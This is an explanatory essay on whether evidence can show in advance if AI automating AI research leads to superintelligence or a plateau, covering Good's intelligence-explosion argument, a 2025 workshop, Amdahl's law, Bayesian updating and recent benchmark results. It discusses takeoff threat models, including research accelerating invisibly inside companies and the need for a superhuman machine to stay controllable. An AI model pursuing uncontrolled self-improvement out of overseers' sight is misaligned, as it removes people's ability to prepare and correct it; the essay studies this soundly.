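# Can evidence settle in advance whether automated AI research leads to superintelligence or to a plateau?

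## The two views and why the timing of evidence matters

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. For most of the field's history people did all of it, but AI companies now hand a growing part of it to the systems they build. Some experts expect this to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in all domains. Others expect progress to level off while AI still falls short of people in some key parts of the research. The disagreement matters to governments and companies today because the two outcomes call for very different preparations, which take time.

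### What AI research consists of

An AI research project might begin when a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if its training text came in a different order. To test this, she designs an experiment with two small models that differ only in that order. Someone writes the code, starts the runs and watches for crashes. Someone then reads the results, which are often ambiguous, and decides whether the team should run a larger trial or work on something else.

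*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sorts such tasks by the two main research jobs at leading AI companies. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and choose between ideas. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and build datasets. The jobs overlap a good deal in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws nearly the same distinction between "engineering" and "research" in *When AI builds itself*.

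Most of this work uses compute, the computing power that trains models, runs experiments and runs finished models. A company can get a more capable model by using more compute for training or by finding methods that need less of it. The efficiency of these methods, called algorithmic efficiency, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a company needed 1,000 units of compute last year to reach some level and needs 250 this year, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Researchers measure capability mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Once models score close to 100%, researchers call the benchmark saturated and can learn little from it about whether the next model is better.

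Toner and colleagues define the automation of AI research as any use of AI that speeds up the research, up to and including AI systems that run all of it. This definition is wide enough to include both a chatbot that finds a bug and a laboratory with no human researchers. They don't cleanly separate AI that helps a researcher from AI that replaces one, because real projects mix the two.

As of December 2026, the automation of AI research is well under way but incomplete. Anthropic estimated, using its own models as raters, that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported these estimates in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In November, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that current systems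 are capable enough to make the long-abstract idea of AI building better AI seem plausible.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats self-improvement as a feedback process in which the improvements from one round add to the capacity for making the next. The process can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computers together, and does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. AI doing a rising share of the work does not by itself amount to self-improvement. A company could let AI write all of its code and still improve its models no faster than before, if writing code was never what limited its pace.

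### Good's argument and the two views

The idea of such a feedback process is about as old as the field. I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave talks on it in 1962 and 1963 and finished his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) in May 1964, according to the paper's own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. Good imagines a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations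 drop that condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes it.

Good also thought such a machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The forecast failed, but that counts only against the date. His argument is weaker where it claims that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but the first improvement adds 1 unit of ability, the next a half, the next a quarter, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, yet the total gain never exceeds 2 units. If the improvements grow instead, there is an explosion. Good's premises allow either outcome. They also start with a machine that already outdoes people at everything, whereas companies today are still on the way there, with AI doing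 some of the research and people doing the rest.

The takeoff view is the modern form of Good's expectation. Its proponents think that AI that does part of the research will speed up the development of AI that does more of it, until AI systems do all of it and progress quickly leads to superintelligence. The best-known statement of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and the resulting models to overturn present estimates of what AI cannot do.

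Under the plateau view, AI remains unable to do some key part of the research. That part is a bottleneck, an input or task that limits the whole process however much the rest improves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, are the usual representatives of this view. Narayanan argued in September 2026 that people can hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, but that they must still do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to write down. He expects the human bottleneck to remain even if AI does every listed task.

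In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which authors from both camps wrote together in late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor still agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet and could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks. They doubt that anyone will reach that point by improving AI inside a laboratory. They think AI would have to learn from use in the real world to become as able as top humans, and that the real world limits how fast this can happen.

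The two views do not cover every possibility. Helen Toner, who led the drafting of *When AI Builds AI*, describes progress as an S-shaped curve in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The length of the curve's flat beginning, the steepness of its middle and the height of its top can vary independently, but people in the debate tend to expect either "short, steep and high" or "long, gradual and low". Toner by default expects something close to a mixed case, with a plateau above human ability. Evidence against a runaway explosion is therefore not necessarily evidence that AI will stall below the human level, and readers who consider only the two views will overestimate what any finding proves.

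It is unclear how many experts hold each view. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, 182 people had been invited, and those who accept an invitation to discuss intelligence explosions are probably not typical of the field. The interviews are therefore better evidence that experts disagree, and roughly along what lines, than of how many hold each view.

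### The workshop of July 2025

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought the two sides together in July 2025 for a day and a half of closed discussions. The participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*; Kapoor, from the other side; Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research; and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. Toner said on The Cognitive Revolution that these four were arguing so intensely before the first break that they continued through it while everyone else went for coffee.

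The participants disagreed wildly about the long run but largely agreed about the next few years. Carlini kept asking the others to name the first observation on which their predictions would differ, and they could not find much. According to a note in the Asterisk essay, which grew out of these conversations, the participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were all surprised that they failed.

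The central finding of *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's January 2026 account of the workshop, is that it will be difficult to decide "in advance", from the evidence people can gather, which of the two clusters of views is right. Each view comes with assumptions that let its holders explain a contrary result as temporary. This judgement came out of a discussion and has not been demonstrated, so it could prove too pessimistic. Toner and colleagues call the task difficult rather than impossible, and the participants agreed that better measurements would be highly valuable anyway. Larsen co-wrote the text, while Kapoor contributed to the discussion but could not take part in the writing, so the two camps did not shape it equally. This is less of a concern because Kapoor and Narayanan themselves confirm in the joint essay that the near-term forecasts overlap.

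Workshop participants differed widely on how likely an intelligence explosion is and how it ranks among the risks of AI, but most accepted that one is possible and that the possibility warrants preparation now. This agreement is limited, because a person who puts the chance at 2% and a person who puts it at 60% could both accept this but would spend very different sums on the preparation. The participants did not settle on strong policy recommendations. They were most interested in ways for outsiders to see what is happening inside AI companies. Toner and colleagues add measures that would be useful in any case, such as better defences against cyberattacks and emergency plans for a sudden jump in capability.

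### What "in advance" means

If a takeoff happens, everyone will eventually know. The difficulty is that the proof may come after the time to prepare has run out. Say that a government needs eighteen months to pass a law and staff an agency, and that the first sign which convinces both camps appears six months before AI systems become dangerous. The sign settles the dispute and arrives a year too late to be of use. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any others: the warning has to be at least as long as the preparation.)

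If AI research accelerates rapidly, there may be little warning, partly because AI companies often use new models internally before they release them. Toner and colleagues describe a case in which research accelerates enormously inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside it. More automation would also leave people understanding the research less well, just when they had less time to react to it. Among the three futures that Anthropic sketches, a stall in the trend gives governments and societies the most time to adapt. But a stall is also hard to confirm early, because a pause of a year or two looks the same at first as a permanent one.

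The time at which evidence arrives is therefore one half of its value, and the other half is how well it separates the views. The standard measure of separation is the likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one view than under the other:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the takeoff view is right) ÷ P(evidence if the plateau view is right)

To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by this ratio. Suppose a reader gives the takeoff view a 20% chance and the plateau view 80%, setting other possibilities aside. The odds of takeoff are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. AI then saturates another coding benchmark, which had a 90% chance of happening under the takeoff view and 80% under the plateau view. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, so the odds rise to about 0.28 and the reader's 20% becomes 22%. The result may be impressive, but it barely changes the reader's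 belief because it was likely under both views.

Another possible observation is an AI system that chooses its own research direction, works on it for a year without human guidance and produces a clearly better model. If the chance of seeing this by some date is 60% under the takeoff view and 10% under the plateau view, seeing it multiplies the odds of the takeoff view by 6, from 0.25 to 1.5, and raises its probability from 20% to 60%. If the date passes and no system has done it, the odds are multiplied by 0.4 ÷ 0.9, and the probability falls from 20% to 10%. But this evidence may come too late, because a takeoff may already have begun by the time an AI system can do such a thing.

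About fifteen weak early results, each with a ratio of 1.125, would together match one result with a ratio of 6 if they were independent, because the ratios of independent observations multiply. Fifteen benchmark scores provide less evidence than that, because the same few models produce them and a model that does well on one coding test will usually do well on the next. Someone who starts by giving either view a probability of exactly zero will stay there whatever the evidence, because any ratio multiplied by zero is zero. Good avoided this problem when he thought about God. He was a Bayesian, a statistician who treats probabilities as degrees of belief that evidence should revise. According to the technology site Gizmodo, he did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could still learn if evidence turned up.

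## What each view predicts at each stage of automation

"Progress will accelerate" and "progress will level off" are hard to test without a date or a level of ability. At the workshop, Toner and colleagues repeatedly found participants misunderstanding each other because they pictured automation differently. They sort these pictures into four models specific enough for evidence to count against them.

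### Four models of automation

In the explosion model, which sets out the takeoff view in stages, AI first does a small part of the work and makes AI research as a whole perhaps 20% faster. Better models then take on longer and more complex tasks, and research becomes 10 times faster than it would be with humans alone, then 100 times, then 1,000. AI can't do some tasks at first, but the faster research soon produces AI that can. People end up doing almost none of the work and understanding little of it.

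The fizzle model starts the same way, with AI taking over a growing share of the research. But each round of improvement brings less than the one before, and capability levels off fairly early even though AI is doing most of the work. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), progress explodes rather than fizzles only if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the output. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives one reason output might not grow that much. Two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one, so a million AI researchers help only if the research splits into different useful tasks that they can do at the same time and then combine. The standard growth models assume that research can be split this way without limit.

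Another model is named after Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much a whole system speeds up when only some of its parts get faster. In this model, AI takes over some areas, such as writing code and running experiments, but never others, such as devising whole research programmes or operating data centres. People still do those at human speed, so research advances at a manageable pace.

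In the expanding pie model, AI could automate any particular task, but people stay central because each advance creates a need for a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research may still move very fast.

Toner and colleagues adapted their drawings of the last two models from a post by Kapoor, but only the Amdahl model closely matches the plateau view. In the expanding pie model, progress need not level off. In the fizzle model it does, but this does not require AI to fall short of people at anything, since a company could automate every research task and still run out of worthwhile improvements. Proof that AI can do every part of the research would therefore refute the Amdahl model but not the fizzle model.

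### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do half of the work ten times faster. Fifty of the days shrink to 5, the other 50 stay as they were, and the project takes 55 days. The overall speed-up is 100 ÷ 55, or about 1.8. Amdahl's law puts this in general form, with p for the share of the work that AI does and s for how much faster AI does it:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

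| Share of work AI does (p) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI does half of a laboratory's work, it can at most double the laboratory's pace, however fast the AI gets. A company's report that its research now goes twice as fast is therefore consistent with both views. Someone who expects a plateau can say that p, the share of the work done by AI, has reached 0.5 and will stay there, while someone who expects takeoff can say that p is passing 0.5 on its way to 1. Larger speed-ups can also be ambiguous. A speed-up of 9.2 appears twice in the table, once close to a ceiling of 10 and once far below a ceiling of 100.

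The share p is measured in the time the work used to take, and can be quite different from a share of tasks or lines of code. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August. If that were a share of working time, and everything else went at its old speed, Claude could have sped up the research by at most a factor of 1.35.

Most of the acceleration also comes very late. If AI speed is unlimited, going from no automation to 50% doubles the pace of research, and so does going from 98% to 99%. A long record of modest gains would therefore precede either outcome, and automating the last few percent of the work may matter most.

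Plateau arguments sometimes apply Amdahl's law too freely. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, warns that if many hard bottlenecks remain, a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that suit AI would make only a small difference overall. That is right if those parts are 30% of the work, where the overall speed-up is a factor of 1.4, but not if they are 90%, where it is a factor of 9.

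The law also assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In practice a laboratory that is short of good ideas but has cheap experiments can test a lot of mediocre ideas instead. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for such trade-offs. His model describes a laboratory that spends a fixed budget on people and machines as well as it can. After some rearrangement, its speed-up over all-human research is

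speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/Cᵏ)^(1/k)

Here p is the share of tasks that machines do, and C is how much more research output a dollar buys from machines than from people at those tasks. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how strong the bottlenecks are. At k = 1 the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. At k = ½, a laboratory with very good AI on half of its tasks can go up to 4 times as fast, compared with 2 times at k = 1. With AI on nine tenths of its tasks, it can go up to 100 times as fast, compared with 10. Speed still has a ceiling as long as people do any of the tasks, but that ceiling may be very high. This makes the observed doubling even harder to interpret, because it could come from AI doing half of the tasks under strict bottlenecks (k = 1) or only 29% of them under looser ones (k = ½).

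Jones also calculates that when AI gets 1% better at tasks it already does, research speeds up by 1% times the machines' share of spending. If machines take 40% of the budget, research goes 0.4% faster. That share shrinks as the AI improves, because money moves to the human work that now limits progress, and it grows when AI takes on new tasks. A laboratory limited in the way the Amdahl model describes should therefore spend a rising share of its budget on people. This would be a useful sign, but AI companies also buy compute for experiments, which could hide the shift.

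### Where the predictions part

The table below shows what the four models predict at three stages. In the early stage, AI helps people who still direct and check the research. In the middle stage, it does most of the work that people can clearly specify. The late stage is when, on the takeoff view, AI would run everything.

| Model | Early | Midway | Late | What first sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
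| Explosion | Modest speed-up, perhaps 20% | Speed-up approaches 10 times; hard tasks soon give way | 100 times and more; people have almost no role; AI far above human ability | Midway: the tasks left to people become fewer and progress speeds up |
| Fizzle | Same | AI's share keeps rising, but capability gains do not speed up | Research largely automated; capability levels off | Midway: more automation without faster progress |
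| Amdahl's law | Same | Speed-up nears a ceiling | People still do the same few tasks; steady, manageable progress | Midway: the same tasks stay on the list year after year |
| Expanding pie | Same | AI does the old tasks and people move to new ones | Possibly very fast progress, with people still central | Midway: new kinds of human task keep appearing |

All the views predict the same thing for the early stage, which is why Carlini's question to the workshop got so little in reply. Their predictions differ in the middle stage, but even then, how much faster research has become is not enough to tell them apart. Suppose AI does all of last year's work in almost no time, but this year's models need new human work amounting to a fifth of the old total. Research then goes five times as fast, exactly as it would if people had kept a fifth of the original tasks. To distinguish these cases, an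 observer has to know whether people are doing new tasks or old ones. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking which tasks make up AI research, since a steady supply of new ones that resist automation would be some evidence that people will continue to have a role in it.

Forethought separates two questions: how much progress speeds up when AI takes over research from people, and whether it keeps accelerating afterward. A laboratory might jump to ten times its old pace in the year AI takes over and then stay there. That jump would look like the start of an explosion, but supporters of that view would need to see the pace rise again before claiming it as evidence. Forethought also expects any acceleration to end as progress nears physical limits, so a plateau counts against the takeoff view only if it comes at too low a level.

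The takeoff side has lowered its predictions for the early stages of automation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding and, later, superintelligence. The December 2025 version puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because the group now expects smaller speed-ups before that point. The change is reasonable, but it brings the two camps' early-stage predictions closer together, so disappointing productivity gains are now weaker evidence against a takeoff than they would have been under the older model.

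*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, forecasts when AI research will be automated but leaves open how fast progress will be afterwards. Someone could accept the 2032 date and still expect a plateau in 2033, although forecasts of automation are often read as forecasts of takeoff. The model leaves this open because it does not treat coding and research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running, as separate abilities. The AI Futures Project's model includes a second phase, in which AI with superhuman research taste speeds up research beyond what automated coding achieves.

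### What researchers expect and why

The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also mostly agree on the early stages, with 17 of the 25 describing roughly the same path. At first, AI tools speed up everyone's work while people check the results. Then AI handles parts of a project on its own under human direction, and finally it runs whole research cycles. Their predictions diverge after that point.

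People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work and a company researcher who thought the change would be gradual and visible. The split is also only roughly measured, because the team had Claude sort the transcripts by position. The company researchers pointed to how often they had watched earlier objections fail, while academics had in mind decades of broken promises. Both groups are drawing on real experience, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and optimism helps the companies raise money.

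When asked what might hold automation back, participants mentioned compute in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI can produce any number of ideas, and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. One PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre while a few are enormously valuable, and that models tend to learn what is typical of their data instead of what is exceptional. If the student is right, judging ideas could well be the part of the work that stays with people in the Amdahl model.

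Field and colleagues also asked what would change participants' minds. Coding came up most often, in eight interviews. A professor in China, for instance, named an AI that can write 10,000 lines of code without an error. But all four models are compatible with excellent coding, so this milestone barely distinguishes them. A tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, which another participant proposed, would distinguish them better. If the gain held for all of the research and the bottlenecks were strict, AI would be doing at least 90% of the work, though the remaining 10% might never be automated.

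The better proposals test the disputed ability directly. The PhD student wanted to see AI invent a new approach to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training, and confirm that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A researcher at a large technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. Success at either would be hard to reconcile with the claim that ideas and judgement will continue to come from humans. Failure would be less informative, because the explosion model also predicts that some tasks will resist automation for a while.

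### A position outside both camps

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a new research organisation and places it on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable AI and its effects. It criticises both those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who treat today's institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. The three place themselves in the remaining quadrant, which takes both the technology and the obstacles seriously, so it would be a misreading to treat Narayanan and Kapoor simply as spokesmen for a plateau.

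They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, partly to get early warning of its effects. But they doubt that success on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest of research, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect fast near-term progress in making existing systems more efficient, where anyone can measure the result, but they do not expect that alone to produce a broad, explosive improvement.

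In terms of the four models, this is partly Amdahl's law and partly an expanding pie. AI as Normal Technology names compute and data from real-world experiments as possible bottlenecks, and adds that there may be others nobody has noticed because they aren't yet holding anything up. It points out that few people saw the importance of good reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error) until they turned out to be useful, or of energy infrastructure until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. These examples are fair, but they also support the other side, because companies responded to each need with large amounts of money and effort. Recurring bottlenecks are evidence for a plateau only if each takes longer to clear than the last, or if people always have to clear them.

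Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether the remaining bottlenecks will be easy to remove. If so, they expect dramatic returns from better AI. They therefore disagree with the takeoff camp about the likely answer to a factual question, and more evidence could in principle change that answer.

### Slow effects outside AI companies

Much of what people say about a plateau concerns the world outside the laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. If cures arrive slowly for that reason, the delay isn't evidence about whether AI can do AI research.

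The same goes for the gap between inventing a technology and using it widely. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, finds that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. It lists these as separate claims, and a reader can accept either without the other.

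Economic growth is an especially poor guide. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes recent work by the growth economist Chad Jones (not the Jones of the research model above). In a model he built with Christopher Tonetti, automation eventually makes growth accelerate, but output is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Even unlimited automation of all cognitive work would raise output by only about 50%. Amdahl's law gives the same answer, because cognitive work is about a third of the economy and 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓) is 1.5. These results depend on the rest of the economy improving slowly, and superintelligence might change that, for example by designing capable robots. But they show that a takeoff inside AI companies could go on for some time without showing up in growth statistics.

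People also disagree about how long the delay would last. Toner and colleagues report that some workshop participants thought it was self-evident that AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would need costly new data for each field, because AI companies have plenty of data about their own research but not about farming or medicine. It might also have to learn by trial and error, where each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether models need less data to learn a new task as AI research becomes more automated. If they do, the delay is likely to be short; otherwise, governments could have some time to respond even after AI has taken over the research.

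## How each view absorbs contrary evidence

None of the four models specifies exactly which task AI will master next, or when. Someone who encounters contrary evidence can therefore keep their larger view and revise a smaller belief that went with it. Toner and colleagues give one example for each camp.

### The workshop's two examples

When the workshop met, the best models struggled to operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard, which most office workers do without thinking. Someone who expects a plateau could take this as a sign that the models lack general intelligence, however well they write code. Someone who expects a takeoff could reply that the models already have the ability and the fault lies in the software that shows them the screen and turns their output into clicks, so scores will rise quickly once engineers improve it. They could even cite the bottleneck as a reason to expect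 faster growth. If AI does 90% of the research at unlimited speed and computer use accounts for half of the rest, then by Amdahl's law, fixing computer use would raise the overall speed-up from 10x to 20x.

The other example starts from the growing share of tasks that AI can do, which the takeoff camp counts as a step towards full automation. The plateau camp can answer that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusual because they are easy to mark off, describe and grade. If this is right, fast progress on them only means that AI will sooner reach the tasks it can't do. Toner and colleagues cite an essay on this point, *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, by Steve Newman, one of the workshop's organisers. The plateau camp's answer also has some independent support. Messy tasks, which have vague instructions, need a lot of context or lack a clear measure of success, are rare in AI tests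 because clean ones are easier to write and score. Benchmark results could therefore go on rising for years without anyone learning much about how well AI handles messy work.

Both replies are reasonable, but it is hard to say when either would stop being so. The tooling may still be at fault if computer use is poor in three years, and if AI takes over another third of the tasks, those may have been easy too. The fact that research has not hit a ceiling so far doesn't help much either because, as Toner and colleagues point out, a ceiling that research has not yet reached looks the same as no ceiling.

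### Duhem, Quine and two planets

In *Underdetermination at the frontier*, elsiejang1 identifies this difficulty as a general one that philosophers of science call underdetermination, where the evidence fits more than one theory.

A theory rarely predicts an observation on its own. It needs auxiliary assumptions, which are background beliefs about instruments, conditions and other theories. If the predicted observation fails to appear, the theory and its assumptions cannot all be true, but logic alone does not show which are false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge in 1951, writing that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one changes enough other beliefs. Likewise, the takeoff view predicts nothing about mouse clicks without assumptions about the tooling, what the test measures and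 how soon the improvement should come.

The standard example comes from astronomy. In the 1840s Uranus was not following the path that Newton's laws predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every planet. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in September 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that place. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's laws predicted, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it did not exist. This time the laws were wrong, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915.

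elsiejang1 argues that nobody could have known in advance which belief to revise, and that the AI debate is in the same position. The essay goes further than the workshop did, however, when it says that no evidence can decide the matter in advance. The planets also suggest a less gloomy lesson. Both of Le Verrier's proposals were good science when he made them, because each told other astronomers where to look. One search succeeded on its first night and the other kept failing. It would have been bad science to go on inventing reasons why Vulcan stayed hidden.

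The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned this difference into a rule around 1970. He argued that scientists protect a hard core of beliefs by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it. An adjustment is progressive if it predicts something new, and more so if the prediction comes true. It is degenerating if it only accommodates known facts. But Lakatos judged a whole series of adjustments over time, and accepted that a degenerating research programme could recover. His rule is therefore more useful for explaining in hindsight why a theory deserved to lose than for warning a government eighteen months ahead.

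### The price of a rescue

Probability allows a quicker judgement, because it shows how much confidence people should lose in their view even when they can explain away contrary evidence. Suppose a reader gives each view 50%, and AI cannot yet do a task that holds up research. The reader thinks the chance that AI masters this task within two years is 0.9 under the takeoff view and 0.3 under the plateau view. If AI does master it in that time, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the probability of the takeoff view rises to 75%.

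The plateau side now says that the task was easy, so AI had a 0.8 probability of solving it. If the reader simply replaces 0.3 with 0.8, the ratio shrinks to 1.125 and the probability of the takeoff view is only 53%. This removes almost all of the evidence for takeoff without penalizing the plateau side for changing its estimate after the result.

The mistake is to treat the plateau side as though it had been certain all along that the task was easy. Suppose its members had given that assumption a probability of 0.4 beforehand, and that AI's success had a probability of 0.8 if the task was easy and 0.1 if it was not. Under the plateau view, success then had a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. The probability of the takeoff view rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.38), or 70%.

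| Possibility | Before | Chance that AI masters the task | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 50% | 0.9 | 70% |
| Plateau, and the task was easy | 20% | 0.8 | 25% |
| Plateau, and the task was not easy | 30% | 0.1 | 5% |

The plateau side is right to become more confident that the task was easy. If the plateau view is correct, the probability that the task was easy has risen from 40% to 84%. But the probability that the plateau view is correct has still fallen from 50% to 30%.

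A plateau supporter could avoid this loss by saying in advance that the task is easy and AI will probably master it, but failure would then be weaker evidence against the takeoff view. If AI had a 0.8 chance of mastering the task under the plateau view, and so a 0.2 chance of failing, failure would lower the probability of the takeoff view to 33%. With the original 0.3 chance of mastery, failure would have lowered it to 12.5%.

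The same arithmetic applies to a missed takeoff forecast. Suppose the takeoff camp expected AI to run a whole research project by the end of some year, and a miss had a probability of 0.3 under the takeoff view and 0.9 under the plateau view. When the year ends without it, the probability of the takeoff view falls from 50% to 25%. Its supporters explain the miss by saying that new chips arrived late. If they treat the delay as certain from the start, so that a miss had a probability of 0.8 under their view, the probability of that view falls only to 47%. If they had given the delay a 40% chance beforehand, with a miss having a probability of 0.8 with a delay and 0.1 without one, it falls to 30%.

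The more often a forecast misses, the more it matters whether the calculation counts how unlikely each excuse was beforehand. After three misses, each with a new excuse that had a 40% chance of being true, the takeoff view has a probability of 7%. If the calculation ignores the chance that the excuses were false, the probability is still 41%.

All these figures are invented. In practice, the 0.4 is the hardest to find, because after the event people tend to remember having thought their explanation more likely than they did. What they wrote beforehand is the best guide.

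### Computer use since the workshop

The mouse and keyboard have become a much weaker example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates ordinary computer software, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the things that improved again in November.

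Those who called the problem temporary were largely right, but it is less clear whether they were right about its cause. OpenAI improved the model and the software around it at about the same time, and reports that the two together made some web tasks 1.9 times as fast. If tooling had been the only problem, a 2025 model should do nearly as well as a newer one when given 2026 tools, but these figures compare newer models and so don't test that. The plateau view also doesn't depend on this example, since operating a graphical interface was never the part of AI research most likely to resist automation.

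### ARC-AGI-3

Another test, ARC-AGI-3, makes it possible to separate the effect of the model from that of the tooling, because researchers ran the same models on it in different ways. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions they take with a human baseline, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

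In March 2026, people could solve all of the games in the ARC-AGI-3 test, and the best AI systems scored below 1%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the test, already thought that reasoning models could automate a field only if they had enough knowledge of it and could get exact feedback on their answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) described efficient adaptation to new problems, of the kind that leads to major innovations, as "still well outside our reach".

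In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company as puzzled, since the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI attributed the result to the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

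It was fair for OpenAI to blame the tooling, because that explanation could be tested by checking whether the same model did better with other settings. But the model still scored far below people, so the settings explained only part of the failure. François Chollet, who designed the test, accepted the general point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings open to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark.

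*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why that rule matters. The harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% on the public games without any change to the model. Takeoff supporters can say that the model already had the ability, while plateau supporters can say that people supplied the method, and that finding a method for an unfamiliar problem is much of what the test was meant to measure.

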